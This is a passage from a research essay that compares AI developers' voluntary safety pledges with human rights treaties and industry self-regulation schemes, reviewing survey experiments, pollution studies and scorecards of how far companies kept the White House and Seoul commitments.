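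Timing could still produce a selection effect. Creamer and Simmons suspect that new democracies put off reporting until they are ready for the political consequences. If they wait until reforms are under way, the review will seem to have caused improvements that began before it. Von Stein found a similar pattern at the International Monetary Fund, where countries lifted their currency restrictions before they signed.

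Courts also complicate the comparison, because governments that accept identical treaty terms can face very different enforcement at home. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* argues that researchers should study the decisions to ratify and to comply together, since effective courts may constrain a government after it ratifies and so give it more reason not to ratify.

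The objection applies less to sanctions in trade treaties. Governments tempted to cheat, like the two in Downs and colleagues' tariff model, still have a reason to accept sanctions, because the sanctions also restrain the other side. A government that tortures has no such reason, so adding sanctions to a human rights treaty might mainly drive away the members they were meant to change.

Governments might accept stronger checks if membership brought them something else they wanted. The European human rights system, which countries must join before entering the European Union, has the best compliance rate of the three systems that OpenGlobalRights compares. Europe's wealth and stronger courts probably explain part of that. Government contracts could give AI developers a similar incentive if companies had to accept outside checks to get them.

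## Survey experiments on broken promises

If treaties and reviews work through people at home, as the Latin American evidence suggests, those people have to care when a leader breaks a promise. The penalty they impose on the leader is what political scientists call an audience cost.

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record. A president who expects voters to punish an empty threat will avoid making one, so the cases in which the punishment would have been worst never happen. Researchers can get around this by inventing a broken promise and giving different versions of the story to randomly chosen groups of people. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions must be the reason.

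### Presidents who back down

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told 1,127 American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out. In the other, the president threatens to drive the invaders back by force. In both versions, the invasion then continues, the president sends no troops, and the invaders take over the neighbour.

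Of those who read that the president had stayed out from the start, 33 percent disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 49 percent of those who read about the empty threat. Allowing for the margin of error, the 16-point difference could be as small as about 10 points or as large as 22, so the effect is fairly secure. It was larger when the president had escalated further before giving up, and it was strongest among politically active people, whom a politician has most reason to fear.

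Many respondents seemed to worry about the reputation of the country and its leaders. But some may have disliked the president threatening war in the first place, and the 16 points would include them too.

A larger problem, which Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, is that Tomz did not compare the 16-point loss from backing down with the loss from going to war. They ran two large experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war. If backing down loses a president 16 points and a war would lose 25, the president will back down and the threat was never very credible. A company deciding whether to break a pledge will likewise compare the bad press it expects with what it would lose by holding back a product.

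AI safety pledges also differ from threats of force because the most demanding ones are promises not to act. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argued that if the public cares about consistency, it should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. Their survey experiment suggested that the public does punish this. That makes it easier to extend the idea of audience costs to a developer that promises not to release a dangerous model and then releases it, though people may judge companies differently from presidents.

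### Does a treaty change what people think of torture?

Simmons's account of how treaties work domestically depends on citizens caring that a policy breaks a treaty, beyond whatever they already think of the policy.

Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, used two national surveys in the United States to test whether international law affects public support for torture. He chose torture as a hard case for international law, since people who think it will prevent an attack may not care what a treaty says. Learning about the legal commitment reduced support by about 6 percent, and the effect was strongest in the scenarios where the pressure to torture was greatest.

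Wallace also varied the agreement's design. Whether it was legally binding made little difference to people's answers, which depended more on how precise the rules were and whether a third party could enforce them. If this carries over to AI companies, the public may not mind much that a safety pledge has no legal force, but a vague pledge that no outside body could enforce would be a weak basis for public anger. Political ideology also affected people's answers, in directions that depended on the agreement's design.

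Americans asked about torturing foreign detainees may be thinking about retaliation by other countries. Chilton (2014), in *The Influence of International Human Rights Agreements*, instead picked a purely domestic subject, the use of solitary confinement in American prisons. In April 2013 he paid 1,859 people 50 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole.

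Chilton had all participants read a description of solitary confinement and an argument for keeping it. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that critics say the practice violates prisoners' human rights, and a third group read instead that critics say it violates human rights treaties the United States has signed. Chilton then asked all participants whether they approved of a reform that would end solitary confinement except in extreme cases.

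Support for the reform, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 4.13 both in the control group and among those who read about human rights, so the moral argument did not raise average support. Among those who read about treaties, it averaged 4.34. Chilton puts the increase at roughly 4 percent, close to Wallace's result.

Republicans moved by 0.43 points and Democrats by 0.17, which is surprising because earlier work had found Republicans less responsive to international law. Democrats already supported the reform more, so they had less room to move. Both estimates are also so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

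The answers to Chilton's follow-up questions fit poorly with the theory of audience costs. He asked people whether the country should change its policies to honour its treaties, whether solitary confinement is immoral, and whether the treatment of American prisoners should conform to international standards. He then estimated how much of the treaty's effect each answer explained. Only the answer about international standards helped to explain the effect, accounting for about half of it. His respondents seem to have been bothered more that their country was out of line with others than that it had broken its word.

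That was one experiment, and this way of tracing causes is less reliable than the random assignment itself. But if the finding is right, a company that breaks a safety pledge may get away with it as long as its competitors are doing the same.

Tomz's effect looks several times larger than the other two, but the measures differ. Tomz counted how many more people disapproved of a leader, while Chilton averaged people's ratings of a policy on a scale. A difference in size would still make sense, because Tomz's president had personally made a threat shortly before abandoning it. Chilton's respondents were reacting to treaties that most of them had probably never thought about, and the claim that the United States was violating them came from unnamed critics.

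An effect of 4 percent could matter where opinion is evenly split and campaigners are ready to use it. It is unlikely to change what a government does by itself, and Chilton says he tested only one of the steps between joining a treaty and treating people better.

### Pledges that make regulation less popular

A voluntary promise can also change the behaviour of the people who hear it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked whether companies can prevent strict laws by restraining themselves a little. In an article for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra gives the example that circuit breakers, which automatically pause stock trading, may keep the government from imposing a tax.

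The three researchers ran experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials. They told some respondents that companies had adopted a voluntary programme, then compared their support for tougher government regulation with that of respondents who weren't told this. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

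One would expect activists to be the first to suspect a trick, so it is striking that they responded at all. Officials matter even more because they write the rules. If they relax when an industry makes a promise, the industry benefits immediately, before anyone can know whether it will keep its word.

Hathaway suspected that ratifying treaties had a similar effect but couldn't isolate it in her data. The environmental experiments can isolate the effect, but only for companies and only on what people say they want.

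The reaction may be reasonable. If companies have already cut pollution, a strict law would achieve less, and a sensible official might well prefer to work on something else. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that displacing regulation could even benefit society, because self-regulation can be cheaper to run. But if the companies don't make a genuine effort, the public loses the law and gets nothing in return.

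Nearly all the leading American AI developers have signed up to the Seoul commitments, which is close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. But officials might react differently to AI than to pollution, where they have decades of experience with both laws and voluntary schemes.

### What people say about AI companies

A short search found no experiment that told people an AI developer had kept or broken a safety promise and then measured their reaction, though one may exist. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Following Tomz, researchers could tell everyone that a company had released a model without finishing its safety tests, and tell half of them that it had earlier promised to finish the tests first. The difference between the two groups' reactions would measure the effect of the broken promise, separate from the effect of the careless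 release.

The closest experiment is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed nearly 1,200 AI researchers and members of the public. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Their support for the project depended heavily on whether the company had safeguards. The difference in support between AI researchers and the public was much smaller, at 0.29 points on a five-point scale. So people respond to safeguards, at least for this unusual risk, but no participant was told of a company that had promised safeguards and failed to provide them.

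Pollsters in 2025 and 2026 mostly asked whether people want regulation, and most people said yes. In a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, majorities supported government regulation and testing by independent experts. According to Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, 80 percent of the adults in that survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, but the choice between those two options left out voluntary pledges.

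*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that comes closer to the question. Respondents judged possible systems of regulation whose features varied at random, so the results show how much each feature mattered to them. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

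These results don't rule out the possibility that AI pledges have weakened support for regulation. Support might have been even higher without the pledges, and many respondents had probably never heard of them. The Gallup survey also found that a majority favoured companies working together on shared rules, so many Americans apparently want both company rules and government rules. That would make it harder for companies to offer their own rules in place of government ones.

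If a pledge reduces public demand for regulation, it may do so mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, whatever people think of the company's honesty. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), trust in the company was linked to weaker support for strong regulation, but the link disappeared once the analysis included how risky people thought AI was. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no clear link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. Both findings are correlations, so this explanation is a guess that an experiment would have to test.

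### From an answer to an action

All of these experiments tell respondents about the broken promise, but outside a survey people have to notice it themselves. If only one voter in ten heard about an empty threat, Tomz's 16-point effect would shrink to 1.6 points across the whole electorate, and those voters would also be thinking about other issues, such as taxes and petrol prices. Voters don't elect the heads of AI companies, so they can influence them only through the politicians who regulate the companies, and the polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

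There is already some evidence that people's purchases don't match what they say. A February 2026 YouGov poll found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21 percent must have used AI while distrusting it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was increasing while opinions of AI got worse. Malhotra also mentions evidence that consumers care about price and not very much about corporate responsibility. Distrust of AI in general isn't the same as anger at a company for breaking its word, but these polls would give a developer little reason to fear a boycott.

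Public surveys are even less informative about resignations, because only a company's own staff can resign from it. A few dozen senior researchers leaving could hurt a developer more than losing many thousands of customers. A survey of those researchers would be more useful, but telling a pollster that you would quit is easier than quitting, which may mean giving up a lot of money.

A lawsuit requires only one person with a legal claim, however the public feels. Polls might influence whether an elected attorney general sues, but a court can't use them to decide whether a voluntary pledge created any duty.

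Malhotra and colleagues questioned some of the people who make the decisions. An official who says that a voluntary programme makes a new rule less urgent is making a judgement that is part of the job. The study's evidence that pledges weaken the demand for regulation is therefore probably closer to real behaviour than the evidence that the public would punish a company for breaking a pledge.

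## Earlier company pledges and what carries over from states to firms

The research on treaties is about governments, but AI developers are companies. Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, and researchers have tested some of those promises much as they tested treaties.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry, because most Americans did not distinguish between its companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. According to Jennifer Nash, who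 compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes emerged in industries that people saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

Responsible Care's pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so even a trivial cut, such as using less office paper, could in principle satisfy it. Members graded their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none for doing so in the programme's first decade. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish each other.

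In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required these plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the study did not depend on members' self-assessments. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

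Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox also found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by less than 2.

This is better evidence that the programme did little good than that it did harm. King and Lenox also gave each firm its own baseline, as Hathaway had done with countries. The gap between members and non-members after 1990 then became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the before-and-after difference remained. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by turning outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, joining relieved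 some of the pressure on members, as Hathaway suspected ratifying treaties does for governments.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), addressed the question of who joins more directly. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, it estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

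The same two researchers found a better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) compared 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while a steady release of chemicals mostly harms the neighbours. An AI developer likewise has selfish reasons to stop thieves from copying its model weights, but fewer to worry about what customers do with the model.

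### Self-policing under a regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives much of the penalty for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly, fix them and take steps to prevent a repeat. A company that accepts these terms is in effect promising to police itself.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

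Close surveillance helped and explicit threats didn't. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, whereas repeated inspections give it a reason to keep its promise. Promises worked least well for companies with poor records, which most needed to change, and the research on very repressive states is discouraging in the same way.

Short and Toffel studied promises to obey existing law, so inspectors could fine a site that broke them. The early AI pledges were not legally enforceable in this way.

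### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact, a voluntary programme for companies, in 2000. To join, a company sends a letter in which its chief executive supports ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members must publish yearly progress reports, which the Compact does not verify. The organisers wanted companies to learn from each other and deliberately made it easy to join.

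The UN Global Compact expels members, including 657 companies in 2014, according to Arent Fox's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants* (2015). But it expels them for failing to submit reports, so a company with an awful record can stay as long as it keeps reporting.

Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members of the UN Global Compact with non-members among 2,950 large American companies from 2000 to 2010. They used ratings by investment analysts, who gave companies good marks called "strengths" and bad marks called "concerns". A company could earn a strength fairly cheaply, for instance by writing a human rights policy or starting a recycling programme. Concerns covered problems that are expensive to fix, such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour abuses in the supply chain. Earlier research had found that the environmental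 concerns tracked companies' measured pollution, but the strengths did not.

Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than others. After joining, they gained, on average, about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members did. So members took more low-cost steps while the problems that were expensive to fix got worse. The pattern was weaker but still clear when Berliner and Prakash compared each member with five companies of similar size and profits. It also held when they accounted for the possibility that analysts examined members more closely.

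Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, so a few scandals could strongly affect the result. Companies may also join because they see trouble coming, and their concerns would then have risen anyway. Berliner and Prakash tried to rule this out by isolating the part of membership that came from imitating other companies in the same industry, and found even larger effects. But an industry may sign up together because critics are attacking all of it, so that test is not decisive. The Compact probably did not make companies worse, but it is harder to argue that it led them to make expensive improvements.

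### Outside auditors and public numbers

Outside certification is an obvious remedy. ISO 14001 is an international standard for the procedures a factory or other site uses to find and correct its environmental problems. A site can declare its own compliance, but the organisation behind the standard strongly encourages outside audits, and certified sites need a new audit every year. At the time of the main study, setting up and auditing the system cost roughly $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

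In that study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American industrial sites, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a site spent out of compliance with air pollution rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The benefit was somewhat smaller for sites that already had perfect records.

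In Potoski and Prakash's unadjusted figures, the difference was much smaller. Certified sites were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and other sites 12.5 percent, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from their adjustment for which sites seek certification. That adjustment is reasonable in principle, since sites with middling records were the most likely to join, but it depends on strong statistical assumptions.

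Other research on the standard is mixed. *Covenants with weak swords* found that certified sites cut their emissions more than others in a sample of over 3,000 sites. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list several studies that found no effect. The results may be mixed partly because certification leaves companies a good deal of freedom. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected.

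Responsible Care provides a more direct test because it made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Berliner and Prakash cite an early draft of a study of this change as evidence that members began to pollute less than non-members. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible average effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no clear effect on accidents either.

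Audits may have achieved little because they mainly checked procedures instead of results. ISO 14001 requires a site to have a system for managing pollution but does not require it to pollute less, and the Responsible Care codes also concentrated on procedures. An auditor could likewise certify an AI developer for holding all the safety meetings in its framework even if its model remained dangerous.

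Some companies cut pollution without an auditor. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency started the 33/50 programme, in which companies promised to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Potoski and Prakash cite research by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, who found that the programme reduced releases. The pledge set numerical targets with deadlines, and the government already published each plant's releases of these chemicals.

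The American nuclear industry had both inspections and a government regulator that could act on them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect power stations. King and Lenox describe two cases in which the institute passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It also had fewer members than the chemical programme, and they hardly competed with each other because of regulation. In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

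### How companies differ from states

Competition makes AI developers less likely to keep their pledges, especially promises to delay or stop, because a developer that holds back a finished model for three months may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government that stops torturing prisoners faces no such disadvantage against a neighbour that carries on. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, because a whole industry shares the benefit of a good reputation but each company pays for its own precautions. However, a competitor has a motive to expose a breach, which foreign governments rarely have with torture, though it may keep quiet if it is breaking a similar promise.

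Companies also answer to owners who mostly want a return on their money. That makes expensive promises harder to keep, though it helps with cheap ones that protect the company's reputation. Lenox points out that the owners of a closely held firm may accept lower profits for a cause they believe in, while a company with thousands of shareholders has less freedom to do so. Investors could also favor keeping expensive promises if they came to think a disaster might bankrupt the company.

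Pressure from staff will probably make AI companies more likely to keep their pledges. A prison guard under a dictatorship who objects to torture has few safe options, but an AI researcher can often find another well-paid job within weeks. Researchers also know whether the promised safety tests took place. They have less influence if they own shares that would lose value in a scandal or have signed agreements not to talk. Resignations can also leave a company with fewer people willing to object the next time.

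Courts also matter more for companies than for states. A dictator may control the judges who would hear a torture case, but an AI developer usually doesn't control the courts where its customers and investors can sue. Consumer law in many countries forbids businesses to mislead customers, so a safety pledge may be evidence of deception even if it creates no duty by itself. The legal scholar Johnston argues that market pressure alone won't produce honest information, since every company wants to hide bad news and exaggerate good news. Hiring a private certifier doesn't remove the need for legal liability for misleading statements, because people also need a reason to trust the certifier. Vanessa Burbano and Magali Delmas, quoted by Columbia Business School, similarly argue that the threat of exposure would deter false environmental claims much more if exposure had legal consequences.

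The risk of a lawsuit makes companies more likely to keep their written pledges. It also gives their lawyers a reason to pledge less, or to replace "will" with "may".

Companies can rewrite their own pledges, which makes their compliance look better than a state's but makes the pledges less effective. No government can amend or leave the torture convention overnight, but an AI developer can revise its framework the same day it releases a model that the old version would have blocked. Anyone who checks only the current version will find no breach, so a fair test has to compare the company's conduct with the text in force when it started training the model.

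The last difference is the amount of evidence, since there are nearly two hundred states but perhaps ten leading AI developers. Suppose five of ten developers sign a pledge, and four of the signers later run a certain test, compared with two of the five non-signers. Even if signing had no effect, at least four of the six developers that ran the test would be signers about a quarter of the time. With a hundred companies in each group and the same percentages, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

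There are too few AI developers to run the kind of statistical tests used in the treaty research, so the analysis has to rely more on individual cases. But a small group is easier to monitor, which helps compliance. For example, one journalist can read ten safety frameworks in a weekend.

These differences make the analogy weakest for promises to hold back a product, because competition should make companies less reliable than treaty members. The analogy is also weak for promises that employees or courts can act on, which companies may keep more reliably than the average repressive government keeps its treaty commitments.

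### Six predictions for AI safety pledges

The six predictions below are inferences from research on companies and treaties, not findings of that research. Each comes with evidence that would count against it.

1. **Free signatures reveal little.** A company's signature on a pledge that is free to sign should be a poor guide to how safely it behaves. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and Hathaway found that countries with the most torture had ratified the torture convention about as often as those with the least. The prediction would be wrong if signers behaved clearly better than non-signers of similar size and wealth, even if they had been just as careful before they signed. With so few non-signers, the Seoul commitments will be a poor test.

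2. **Kept promises are mostly cheap, visible or already planned.** Developers should publish reports and policies more reliably than they delay releases or pay for strong security. This follows from Berliner and Prakash's results, and from Hafner-Burton's finding that governments under criticism held elections more readily than they stopped torture. Downs and colleagues supply the part about promises already planned. Several developers would have to keep promises that cost them months of delay or a large share of revenue, without a commercial reason to do so, before this prediction looked wrong. A single case would be interesting but could be an exception.

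3. **Promises that outsiders cannot check are kept least.** Lupu found that the civil rights covenant improved freedoms whose violation is easy to prove in court, but not protection from physical abuse. Companies show a similar pattern in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, which covers up to 159 countries from 1991 to 2005. More ISO 14001 certificates went with less air pollution in countries with lax rules, but not with less water pollution, which people are less likely to notice. There is an awkward problem with testing this on AI, since nobody can easily see whether a company has kept a promise that nobody can check. Evidence will have to come from leaks, lawsuits or inspectors who gain access later. If they found that hidden security work was as complete as the published reports, the prediction would fail.

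4. **Wording is qualified or rewritten when it starts to bind.** Developers should loosen a capability threshold, or add exceptions to it, as their models get close to it. This has the least direct support of the six, because none of the company studies tracked changes in a pledge's text. It rests on the reservations that states attach to human rights treaties, described in *Committed to Rights*, and on the argument by Downs and colleagues that states prefer promises that ask little of them. Companies can also have good reasons for revising an early framework, such as better tests. If they tightened their rules about as often as they loosened them when a model approached a threshold, learning would be the better explanation.

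5. **Compliance is higher where staff, courts, the press or legislators can use the text.** Simmons made this argument about treaties, and she and Creamer later traced how legislators in Latin America used the torture committee's recommendations. Among companies, Short and Toffel found that surveillance by regulators made self-policing more effective, and Christmann and Taylor found something similar for monitoring by customers. A precise promise that employees know about and a court could interpret should therefore do better than a vague one of similar cost. The prediction would suffer if developers kept both kinds equally well, or if they behaved no better in places where the law lets someone enforce their frameworks.

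6. **Stronger enforcement raises compliance but costs signatories or depth.** In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, countries need the threat of punishment to sustain deep promises. Hathaway found that democracies with heavy torture almost never accepted the optional complaints procedure, and Berliner and Prakash warn that strict monitoring may leave a voluntary programme with few members. A strict AI pledge should therefore attract fewer developers, or ask less of them, than a loose one.

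The chemical industry provides some evidence against the sixth prediction. Compulsory certification had no clear effect on pollution or accidents, but it does not seem to have driven most companies out of the programme. In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the American Chemistry Council counts nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo outside audits. But companies must join Responsible Care to belong to the trade association, so leaving would mean giving up the association's other benefits. An AI pledge would need some comparable benefit to keep its members once the checks became strict. The prediction would be wrong if the same developers accepted real penalties for promises at least as demanding as those they made at Seoul and got nothing else in return.

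## Scorecards of how far AI developers keep their pledges

Several groups have graded AI developers on safety, and their data provide a first test of the predictions about pledges that are easy to sign, promises that are easy to keep and promises that outsiders can't check. Only one of the three main scorecards measures how well companies kept a particular pledge. Another grades the wording of their safety frameworks, and the broadest grades their safety practices in general.

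### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signers of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count.

Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the vague wording of the commitments left a lot to judgment.

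The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92 percent on tools for recognising AI-generated sound and images, 64 percent on public reporting, 35 percent on red-teaming, and 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report faults. The lowest average was 17 percent, for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. One passage of the paper gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that figure includes full marks for Palantir, which scores zero in the rest of the paper.

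### Zeros that aren't breaches, and full marks that mean little

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in the company's documents. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well and still score zero because it published nothing about its security. It might have a good reason for withholding this information, since describing its defences in detail could help someone steal the weights.

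Some companies scored zero on commitments that hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues point out that a few signers mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The researchers also scored each company on its flagship model, but the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could lose points over a model that its pledge didn't cover.

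The high scores have similar problems. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the sixteen made models that produce either. Those eight averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum where companies can share information about risks, because all were in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models directly.

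Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when it did something else that undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

So 53 percent is the share of indicators for which companies published good enough evidence, and their actual compliance could be higher or lower.

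### Who published the framework promised at Seoul

A company's silence is easier to interpret under the Seoul commitments, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. A signatory that has published nothing has broken that promise, whatever it does in private.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twenty signers. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That makes 60 percent compliance, or 70 percent counting IBM and Samsung.

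Ten of the twelve North American signers had published a framework, but only two of the other eight had (Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates). None of the three Chinese signers had published one. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest of the three scorecards. Some of the other six may have published one since December, so the total of twelve signers with frameworks is a minimum.

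Some of the twelve would have published a framework without the pledge. Anthropic published its framework eight months before Seoul, and METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, already covered three companies. But by December 2025 METR had twelve to compare, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul pledge, had published none. This is the strongest evidence in these data that a pledge changed what companies did, but it isn't conclusive, because lawmakers in Europe and California were beginning to ask for frameworks during the same period.

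Alibaba and DeepSeek did sign the Chinese industry's own safety commitments, and Zhang and colleagues report that five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Outsiders can see very little of the testing that signers promised. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Z.ai and MiniMax, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety test result to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 had a result available by launch.

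The count includes models from before any of these pledges existed, and companies may have tested many of the others privately. Chinese rules also require many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, so regulators may have seen results that the public hasn't. Counting published documents would miss Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai has no published framework, but it publicly gave safety as a reason for the delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

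### How much the frameworks promise

A company can keep its Seoul promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the text of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. A framework scored 0 on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and up to 100 if it dealt with it thoroughly. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

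Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision on each subject from among the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is closer to a measure of the depth of its promises, and doesn't mean that it keeps a third of them. Even so, the text alone can't show how far a promise departs from what the company would have done anyway.

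All twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less for looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet. None reached 25 percent for stating how much risk the company would accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had exceeded its own limits.

Arrangements for who makes decisions and who checks them were also weak, with a median score of 20 percent. This is harder to excuse, because other industries have well-tested models to copy and a framework combining the best provisions of the twelve would have scored 75 percent. Seven frameworks didn't mention internal audits. Most didn't mention an executive responsible for risk, although appointing one would cost very little compared with holding back a product. Companies may have been reluctant to give anyone the power to block their decisions.

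A company can score well for the wording of its pledges and still behave badly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without reporting them. A company could also score well with capability thresholds that are much too high, because the criteria cover whether a process exists, not whether it is any good.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. People who know the criteria can write a document that meets them, so G42's third place may reflect the framework's drafting more than the company's safety.

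### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades.

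Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Many of the indicators have little to do with keeping pledges, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a poor grade. These indicators include how models perform on safety benchmarks, whether a company supplies the military, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

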